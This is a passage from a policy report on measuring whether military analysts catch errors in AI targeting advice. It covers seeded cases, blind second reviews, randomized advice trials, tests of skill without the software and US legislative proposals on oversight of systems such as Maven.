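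The main limitation of planting errors is that it can't test for kinds of error nobody thought to plant. Planted errors can also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), about one image in six looked artificial because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. Badly aligned weapons were easier to spot, but the effect was small: without them, the screeners' miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%. In satellite imagery, a planted launcher might also reveal the test if its shadow fell the wrong way.

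A fake gun at an airport delays a passenger, but a fake target in a live system could lead to a real strike. Warnings to staff would not be enough protection. An army would need safeguards built into the system, such as these:

- Seed cases only where staff read images or assemble folders, never on a list from which anyone assigns weapons.
- Leave the coordinates that a weapon would use empty, even if the reviewer sees a realistic map.
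- Mark each fake invisibly, so that the software refuses to pass it to the next stage, and have a separate system check for the mark again.
- Remove the fake as soon as the reviewer decides, or if the connection fails.
- Try to push a fake through to the weapons stage in an exercise before using any in live work.

Fakes must also stay out of shared intelligence files, where another analyst could cite one as evidence. Reviewers who expect fakes may also approve a doubtful target because they assume it is only a test. Buser and colleagues warn of a similar problem at airports, where screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no fake threat. An army that can't guarantee these safeguards should use seeded cases only in exercises.

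### A blind second review

In a blind review, a second analyst uses the original sources to judge a random sample of targets, without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. This can reveal whether the first reviewer deferred to the software, because the second analyst has no label to defer to. The review requires skilled analysts and access to the original sources. It isn't really blind if the only record is a map that the software made by combining several sources.

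The method is much more useful when combined with logs. For example, a unit might approve 2,000 targets in a month, all of which the software had labelled as military. Second reviewers examine a random sample of 400. A panel that doesn't know who gave which answer then settles each disagreement, using later evidence where there is any. The log shows whether the first reviewer had opened the original image.

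| | Approved without opening the image | Approved after opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the sample | 240 | 160 |
| Second reviewer disagreed | 36 | 8 |
| Panel found the approval wrong | 24 | 4 |
| Share found wrong | 10% | 2.5% |

The army learns more by combining the log with the blind review than from either alone. The log shows that reviewers skipped the image in 60% of cases, which might have been harmless. About 7% of approvals were wrong according to the blind review, but that figure doesn't show where to look for the cause. With both, the army can estimate that there were about 140 wrong approvals in the month, about 120 of them for targets whose image nobody opened. These errors were avoidable, because the second reviewers spotted them using sources the first reviewers could have used.

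Lack of time, rather than the software's label, could explain the whole difference if the first reviewers had 20 seconds for each target and the second had 20 minutes. The army could check by giving a third group the same targets with the label and 20 minutes for each target. If this group accepts most of the wrong labels, the label is probably the problem, but if it rejects them, the first reviewers needed more time.

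The gap between the two columns could also misstate how much opening the image helps. The table would understate the benefit if reviewers opened the image mainly when a target looked doubtful, and overstate it if they opened it mainly on quiet shifts, when they were less tired.

Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, for example if both rely on an outdated record like the one for Minab. The panel should therefore also examine some cases where the reviewers agreed, preferably with newly collected evidence. If the second review finishes before the strike, a disagreement should put the strike on hold, because an army would find it hard to defend bombing a building when it knew its own analysts disagreed about it.

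### Showing advice at random

None of these methods directly measures how the advice affects decisions. An army can measure that by randomly choosing which cases come with advice, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did in the Wisconsin court. Their framework partly overcomes the problem of selective labels. It also applies to targeting, except that the outcome may be revealed by taking action, since striking a building may show what it was, whereas a court learns whether someone offends by releasing them.

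Suppose an army randomly assigns 1,000 candidate buildings to review with AI advice and another 1,000 to review without it, then finds out what every building it strikes was actually used for.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Military buildings struck | 370 | 450 |
| Civilian buildings struck | 30 | 50 |
| Military buildings missed | Unknown | 80 fewer |
| All errors | Unknown | 60 fewer |

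Nobody knows how many military buildings were in either group, but random assignment makes the two numbers about equal. If each group had M of them, reviewers missed M − 370 without advice and M − 450 with it, which is 80 fewer misses whatever the value of M. The advice also led to 20 more strikes on civilian buildings, so total errors fell by 60.

But if striking a civilian building is more than four times as bad as missing a military one, the 20 extra wrong strikes outweigh the 80 extra correct ones, and the advice made decisions worse.

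The result holds only if advice is assigned to cases at random and every case has a real chance of being assigned advice and of being assigned none. The advice must also affect the recorded outcome only through the decision. In the court trial, this meant that arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen a recommendation. In targeting, this assumption is most likely to fail when someone later assesses what a building was. An assessor who has read "missile store" in the file may be biased towards concluding that the building was one, so assessors need to work without seeing the label.

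The framework also assumes that advice on one case doesn't influence decisions on another. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible. An analyst who learns from the software that a certain kind of fence suggests a military site will remember it when assessing the next building without advice. Decisions made with and without advice would then look more alike, and the trial would understate the software's effect. Randomising whole shifts or districts would reduce the problem but leave fewer independent comparisons.

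The court analysis covered 1,891 cases. The judge's decisions matched the formula's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge did not see it and 76% when the judge did. The recommendations changed some decisions without significantly improving them. Someone who looked only at the higher agreement rate might have concluded that the judge was learning to use a helpful tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present the results as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final findings.

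The researchers set limits on the formula's own error rate by assuming first the best and then the worst about the outcomes that nobody observed. The limits are closer together when the judge and the formula agree more often. Researchers can also use the same data to assess software that nobody in the trial used. When Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the cases to the language model Llama 3, it recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judge imposed it. An army could screen an upgrade this way before showing its output to anyone.

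A trial like this can miss a gradual loss of skill. The people who review without advice on Tuesday may have used the software all Monday. If their skill has declined, they will do badly without the software, and it will look more helpful than it would in a comparison with staff who had never used it.

### Introducing the system unit by unit

To help capture slow effects, an army can give the software to whole units at different times, using a lottery to decide the order, until every unit has it. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design. Evaluators measure all the units throughout, so they can compare, on the same date, units that have the software with those still waiting for it.

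Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose a way to test whether automation erodes the skill of the people who check its work. Evaluators would measure each team's skill before it gets the software, then retest the team without the software at intervals. They would also have to adjust for the date, because more teams get the software over time and any general change in that period could look like an effect of the software. They would give extra training to some teams, chosen at random, to test whether practice prevents the loss.

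The comparison measures the combined effect of the software and everything that comes with it, such as staff cuts and higher quotas. This helps an army decide whether to buy the software but makes it harder to find out what went wrong. The method also needs a fair number of units, and staff who transfer can carry habits from one unit to another.

The extra risk is small if the army could not have equipped everyone at once anyway. Maven's users roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2026, which means many people were waiting for access. Choosing the order by lottery would have had little downside. It would also have avoided the problem in the Airwars analysis of Somalia, where Maven and looser strike rules arrived close together, making their effects hard to separate.

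### Tests without the software

Regularly testing people without the software shows whether they could still do the work if it failed. The tests need new military and civilian cases with known answers, and a record of how much unaided practice each person has had.

Some civilian rules already require both practice and tests. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter and pass an operating test every year. An operator who works too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. The rules for flying by hand are looser. American regulators encouraged airlines to let pilots practise it, but a 2016 audit found that the regulators were poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

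An army would have to decide how much skill is enough, which depends on how quickly it could replace what it loses. If analysts lose 10% of their skill each quarter, and new training takes four quarters to have an effect, a unit must begin an outage with about 37% more skill than the minimum it needs (1/0.9³ = 1.37). These rates are assumptions, and nobody has published such rates for targeting analysts.

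A single person's result is imprecise. With 100 cases containing an error and 100 without, the standard error of a person's sensitivity (d′) is about 0.25, so a fall from 1.6 to 1.3 could easily be due to chance. Averaged over ten analysts, the same fall would be fairly convincing. The test still couldn't show that the software caused the fall, a problem shared by the Polish colonoscopy study. People also try harder when they know they're being tested.

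Gan and Gan add a benchmark for how well a person and software should perform together. If the two rely on separate evidence and the person makes full use of all of it, the square of their combined sensitivity should equal the sum of the squares of their individual sensitivities. An analyst with a sensitivity of 1.5 and software with a sensitivity of 2.0 should reach 2.5 together, since 1.5² + 2.0² = 2.5². With equal numbers of military and civilian buildings and a neutral threshold, that means 77% accuracy for the analyst, 84% for the software and 89% combined. If the analyst scores only 84% with the software, they are adding nothing to it. They may be deferring to it, or both may be relying on the same evidence. Some of the shortfall can also occur because the software gives only a yes-or-no label, which carries less information than a score.

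Scoring the software by itself on recent cases can also reveal, before anyone reports a fault, that its performance has dropped, perhaps because the enemy has changed its camouflage.

### Reports of errors and near misses

A near miss is an error that someone caught before it did harm, such as a wrong label that a lawyer noticed an hour before a strike. Near-miss reports are the best source of information about kinds of failure that no tester imagined. A useful report records what the screen showed, which sources disagreed and how the person noticed the error.

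CSET, the Georgetown research centre that studied Maven, recommends that units appoint "responsible AI" officers to document software flaws and user mistakes, much as the American armed services already report accidents. It also wants units to share performance data with outside experts and to renew their certification regularly.

People can report only the errors they notice, so the unit that defers most to the software may file the fewest reports. A rise in reports may mean that the software has become worse or that staff have become more willing to speak up, so the number of reports does not measure the error rate. Staff will stop reporting if commanders punish them for it. If secrecy rules keep a report inside one unit, another unit may repeat the mistake.

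Seeded cases could help estimate how many errors go unreported. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors but report only 20, they report about a quarter of the errors they catch. If they also report 15 real errors, they probably caught about 60 and missed about 15 more. This works only if real errors resemble the planted ones and the army waits until the end of the shift to tell reviewers which cases were fake.

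### When it is acceptable to withhold advice

When nobody knows whether advice improves decisions, withholding it from some reviewers is risky because the advice may be good. Giving it to everyone is also risky, and the army learns little from doing so. Medical researchers accept random assignment under that kind of uncertainty, but civilians near a target, unlike most patients in a trial, can't agree to take part.

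The strongest objection is that, in live strikes, hiding relevant information from whoever approves an attack may conflict with the commander's duty to weigh it. No trial should withhold a warning that a site is a school or is on the no-strike list, or withhold a missile alert from a crew with a minute to react.

Delaying the advice avoids much of this difficulty. An analyst records a judgement about a fixed building, sees the software's output a few minutes later, and can then revise the judgement. Everyone has the full information before anyone decides on the strike. The army learns what analysts think before the advice and how they respond to it, though not what they would have finally decided without it.

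Intelligence triage, which means choosing what to read first, is a good candidate for a full trial. On randomly chosen days, staff could read reports in order of arrival instead of the software's order, and measure how long the important ones waited. Urgent alerts should stay on throughout the trial. If staff read every report by the evening, the trial only changes when each one is read, but it would be much harder to justify if some reports usually go unread.

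Replaying past cases carries even less risk, because no one's life depends on the answer. Analysts who have never seen last year's targets can review them with or without advice, and researchers can give them false advice on purpose. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training doctors with simulations of this kind and having them form an independent judgement first. But people may take more or less care when they know the strike has already happened.

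Before staff begin using a new system, an army can also run it on live work and hide the output from them. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* suggests this for hospitals. The army can then score staff and software separately without affecting any decision, but this can't show how staff will behave once they see the output.

### What armed forces are known to do

Armed forces may use some of these methods in secret. The public evidence is limited, and much of it is about what rules require or what researchers propose.

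| Method | Public evidence of military use |
|---|---|
| Logs | American rules require some monitoring, but no published results on reviewers' attention |
| Seeded cases in live work | None found, though airports use them routinely |
| Blind second review | Israel reportedly checked a sample of Lavender's output, apparently not blind |
| Advice shown at random | None found in operations |
| Staggered introduction | Armies field systems in stages, but none is known to have randomised the order |
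| Regular tests without the software | Some experiments include unaided runs, but no published long-term results |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Accident reporting exists, while AI-specific reporting is mostly a proposal |

The clearest example of an official requirement is the US Department of Defense's manual, which requires a monitoring plan for each system and a record of unexpected outcomes in the operational environment. Testers must also support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version if problems appear. These provisions mainly concern the software, so an army could meet them in full and still not know whether its analysts catch the software's mistakes.

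The reported hand check of Lavender's selections early in the war shows that an army can measure a system's accuracy during operations. Repeating the check each month, with reviewers who couldn't see Lavender's rating, could have shown whether the 90% figure still held after officers lowered the threshold.

Common standards for this work are also still at the proposal stage. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch called on governments to begin developing shared practices for auditing, reporting and review after military action.

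## Rules on measuring human use, and the obstacles to it

No public American rule clearly requires anyone to measure how often staff accept wrong labels once a system is in use. The Pentagon's test manual comes closest, but it mainly covers testing before fielding and software monitoring. Commanders everywhere have a legal duty to take feasible precautions against harming civilians. A lawyer could argue that this includes knowing how a system affects its users, but the duty doesn't explicitly require a test such as planting 100 wrong labels and counting how many staff accept.

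### Weapons that choose and software that recommends

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets a person has selected.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this leaves out software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks plans. The directive applies if a missile picks out a warehouse by itself, but it doesn't govern Maven's recommendation of the same warehouse if an officer then sends an aircraft with an ordinary bomb, even if the officer looked at the recommendation for only five seconds. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think policymakers have neglected such software because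 they wrongly presume it preserves human judgement.

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It does not appear to have announced a revision in 2026. A House proposal would order a revision that extends the policy to AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change".

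It would also be hard to apply, because many things materially influence a strike, including the weather forecast. The Pentagon could settle some borderline cases by withholding an output in exercises and seeing how many decisions change.

### What the international texts ask for

The United States led the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which dozens of states have endorsed. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits, make informed judgements and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A state could comply by sending every analyst on a course without checking whether the course worked, and there is little evidence that training reduces automation bias.

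Under another clause, governments should rigorously test each system's safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life. A conscientious government could take "effectiveness" to include how well people use the system, but the clause doesn't require this, and the declaration isn't legally binding.

A group of government experts has been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons under a UN arms convention. Its working drafts from 2024 and 2025 listed reducing automation bias among operators as a safeguard but set no method or standard for measuring that bias. The group was due to finish in 2026, so the final wording may differ. Because the text covers only autonomous weapons, even a strict clause on automation bias might not apply to a decision-support system like Maven.

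### Officers, exams and reasoning traces

CSET's proposals cover more of a unit's daily work. Besides the responsible AI officers and incident records described earlier, CSET wants people involved in lethal operations to pass an exam on the system they use. It also wants commanders to decide in advance when and where staff may use the system.

An exam would be most useful if it included wrong advice that looked right, because an analyst can explain automation bias on paper and still accept a system's claim that a bakery is a missile store. The responsible AI officer would also need some independence, since an officer who depends on the commander for promotion may be slow to report that the commander's staff are approving target recommendations without reading them.

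The IAPS memo focuses on what the Pentagon buys. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose standards for reliability and "monitorability", which could require a system to keep a readable record of the reasoning behind its output. This could help investigators establish why software recommended a school as a target. The record wouldn't show whether the officer read the reasoning, so the standard should also cover records of what users opened and decided.

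The memo also recommends that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. With 1,000 targets a day, three stages and 20 minutes per review, that would take 1,000 hours of work a day, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts. An army that adopted the rule without hiring those people would have to propose fewer targets or let the review become a formality. The rule could still be right, but the memo should state which result to expect.

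*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Asking questions takes little effort and needs no new law. Officials would find it hard to answer with a general assurance if legislators asked how many wrong recommendations analysts received in the last test and how many of those they accepted.

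### Congress in 2026

In the United States, section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, but that framework could leave out the people who use them.

Senators introduced several more bills in May and June 2026, and both chambers put AI provisions into their versions of the 2027 defence act. The table draws on Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares them.

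| Proposal | Main subject | What it would require about human use |
|---|---|---|
| Senate version, section 1647 | Autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting | Training to question and override outputs, realistic tests, a store of incident records |
| House version, section 1524 | Revision of Directive 3000.09 | Rules on testing, training, human intervention and audit, including for software that recommends |
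| House version, section 1502 | AI systems in the department | A programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities |
| Schiff's bill | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Tests that assess how people and machines interact |
| Slotkin's bill | Prohibited uses of AI | For a waiver, an error rate no higher than a human operator's |
| Kelly and Cotton's WARP Act | Effects of AI on military personnel | An assessment of when AI improves or degrades human performance |

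The WARP Act comes closest to requiring the Pentagon to measure whether people decide better or worse with the software. It would have the Pentagon identify the jobs where AI's effects on people matter most and consider whether people in those jobs keep their skills. A serious assessment would need scores for people working with and without the software, but officials could instead survey opinions and present the results as an assessment.

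Slotkin's error-rate condition sets a standard, but it compares a machine with a person, as the published DASH 3 figures do. A system could therefore pass easily even if its users accepted most of its mistakes.

The Senate committee's text would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Its incident records would cover system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These incident records would help investigators, but would probably miss most algorithm aversion, because the software hasn't failed when someone dismisses its correct warning. Just Security found that few of the Senate bills specifically require anyone to report failures in how people and machines work together, including overreliance.

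On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that draws on the House's bill and the committee's. Congress had not yet sent it to the president. Negotiators can change or drop provisions, so the wording in the table is evidence of what each side wanted. Only the signed act will establish what the Pentagon must do.

### Secrecy and missing staff

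Even if Congress required the measurements, evaluators would still need access to the images, the later intelligence about each site and, for some questions, the rules of engagement. Without those rules, it may be impossible to judge whether an officer was right to refuse a strike, though evaluators could still judge whether the building was a missile store.

Governments also withhold what they learn. In August 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians. According to Just Security, an Air Force inspector publicly blamed confirmation bias, among other errors, but the military kept the investigation report classified. Outsiders therefore couldn't examine how people had misread the evidence.

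Some of this secrecy doesn't serve the military. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo in which officials blame outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission.

A shortage of skilled testers may be harder to fix. The Senate committee wanted the Pentagon's operational test office to check AI systems under realistic conditions, which would be a large addition to its existing work. But in 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, and the Arms Control Association reported that it faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds in 2026.

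The analysts' time is a smaller problem. The test described earlier, with 29 analysts and 1,160 cases, takes each analyst about 13 hours at 20 minutes a case. The test also needs specialists to build 1,160 realistic cases with known answers and to notice if the planted errors are too easy to spot.

According to Just Security, the offices that study civilian harm have also lost much of their resources since early 2025, though the policies formally remain in place. These offices could help establish what a struck building was. An unnamed defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the administration can't close one of them, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, without a change in the law. The centre could still be left with too few people to investigate anything.

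### Contracts and updates

Several companies' products may contribute to what an analyst sees on one screen. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that Maven has used Anthropic's Claude. According to Just Security, a Pentagon official stated in a June 2026 court filing that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows during the Iran war. If each company keeps its own logs, an evaluator may be able to tell what the officer approved but not which model wrote the summary or what it left out.

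The public doesn't know exactly who can read Maven's logs. An army is generally in a weak position if it has to ask a supplier for evidence of the supplier's own mistakes. It can avoid this by requiring access to the logs in the purchase contract, along with a common format, a fixed retention period and the right to share the logs with independent testers. A record of what an analyst clicked reveals little of a company's code, which the company may reasonably want to protect.

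Updates can also make test results out of date. If a test takes six weeks and the supplier releases a version every two weeks, the results describe software that is three versions old. The Pentagon wants software to change quickly. Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) reports that guidance on AI-assisted development, called "Accelerated Mission Software", took effect on 8 September. A model can also change for reasons unrelated to its quality. In February 2026, after a dispute over safeguards, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI.

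Testers can keep a secret bank of cases, run each new version of the software on it overnight, and sort the errors by kind, so they don't have to start again with every upgrade. Suppose the old version makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, 40 from outdated records and 60 from buildings that look alike. Reviewers catch 10% of the first kind and 70% of the second, so 36 + 18 = 54 errors get through. An upgrade cuts the look-alike errors to 20 but leaves the record errors unchanged. If reviewers behave as before, 36 + 6 = 42 errors get through. The upgrade therefore reduces the software's errors by 40%, but reduces the errors that get past reviewers by only 22%.

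That estimate takes a night instead of six weeks. It fails if people become less careful because the software has improved, or if the new version makes a kind of mistake that nobody has tested. Either possibility is a reason to bring the analysts back, as is a big change to the screen.

### Commanders' incentives and the case for speed

Unless headquarters requires every unit to test its analysts, a commander who wants a good report has little reason to do so. Suppose two units use the same system. One tests its analysts, finds that they accept 40% of wrong labels, and spends a week retraining them. The other doesn't test and keeps working. At the end of the month, the first unit looks worse to headquarters because it has processed fewer targets and has a poor test result on file, even though the second unit's analysts may accept more wrong labels.

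The figures officials do publicise, such as Maven's 100,000 users and 13,000 targets, measure adoption and output. Political pressure also favours adoption. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

The case for speed is serious, because a mobile launcher may fire missiles at people and drive away while an officer is opening a second database. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use against an opponent such as China, because the pace and scale would be so different. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports congressional oversight but warns against controls that constrain AI unnecessarily. He thinks the difficulty will be loosening restrictions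 promptly as the software improves.

These are good reasons not to demand a 20-minute check of every target, but much weaker reasons not to measure human use, because testers can do most of the measuring in exercises or on old cases without delaying strikes. Bender's own proposal depends on measurement, since nobody can tell when to loosen a restriction without knowing whether people and software have become better together. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An army that disagrees could show how many errors its reviewers catch at the pace it intends to fight.

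### What armies could publish

Armies also have good reasons to keep some results secret. Just Security reports that in early testing, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. An enemy could use the snow figure to decide when to move its tanks, though the overall comparison would help legislators decide whether to pay for more testing. Neither result measures how well analysts did with Maven's help, which would probably have been the safest of the three to publish.

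Limits on civilian deaths are sensitive for a similar reason. An enemy that knows the limit can put its headquarters among just enough civilians to exceed it. But most measures of human use can leave out such details.

| Measurement | Could publish | Could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with and without the software | The average difference, with the numbers of people and cases | Results by sensor, weather or type of target |
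| Wrong advice accepted and correct advice rejected | Both shares, rounded, once a year | The kinds of error that reviewers miss most |
| Review time | The change since the software arrived, a year late | Current times and backlogs |
| Errors and near misses | Yearly counts by broad cause | Places, dates and units |
| Work without the software | Whether average scores rose or fell | Scores for any one unit |

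Publishing even a rounded figure can help the enemy. An opponent who learns that analysts accept about 40% of wrong labels knows that decoys are worth building. But most opponents build decoys anyway, and the average doesn't show them which decoy will work. Small counts need more care, since a report of one error involving a hospital could identify the strike. Armies can merge small categories in public reports and give the detail to legislators with security clearance.

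Publication would also give commanders a reason to choose easy cases, so an office outside the chain of command should choose the cases. In the United States, the operational test office's annual report would be a natural place for the results. The negotiated *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill, has a section on the availability of those reports.
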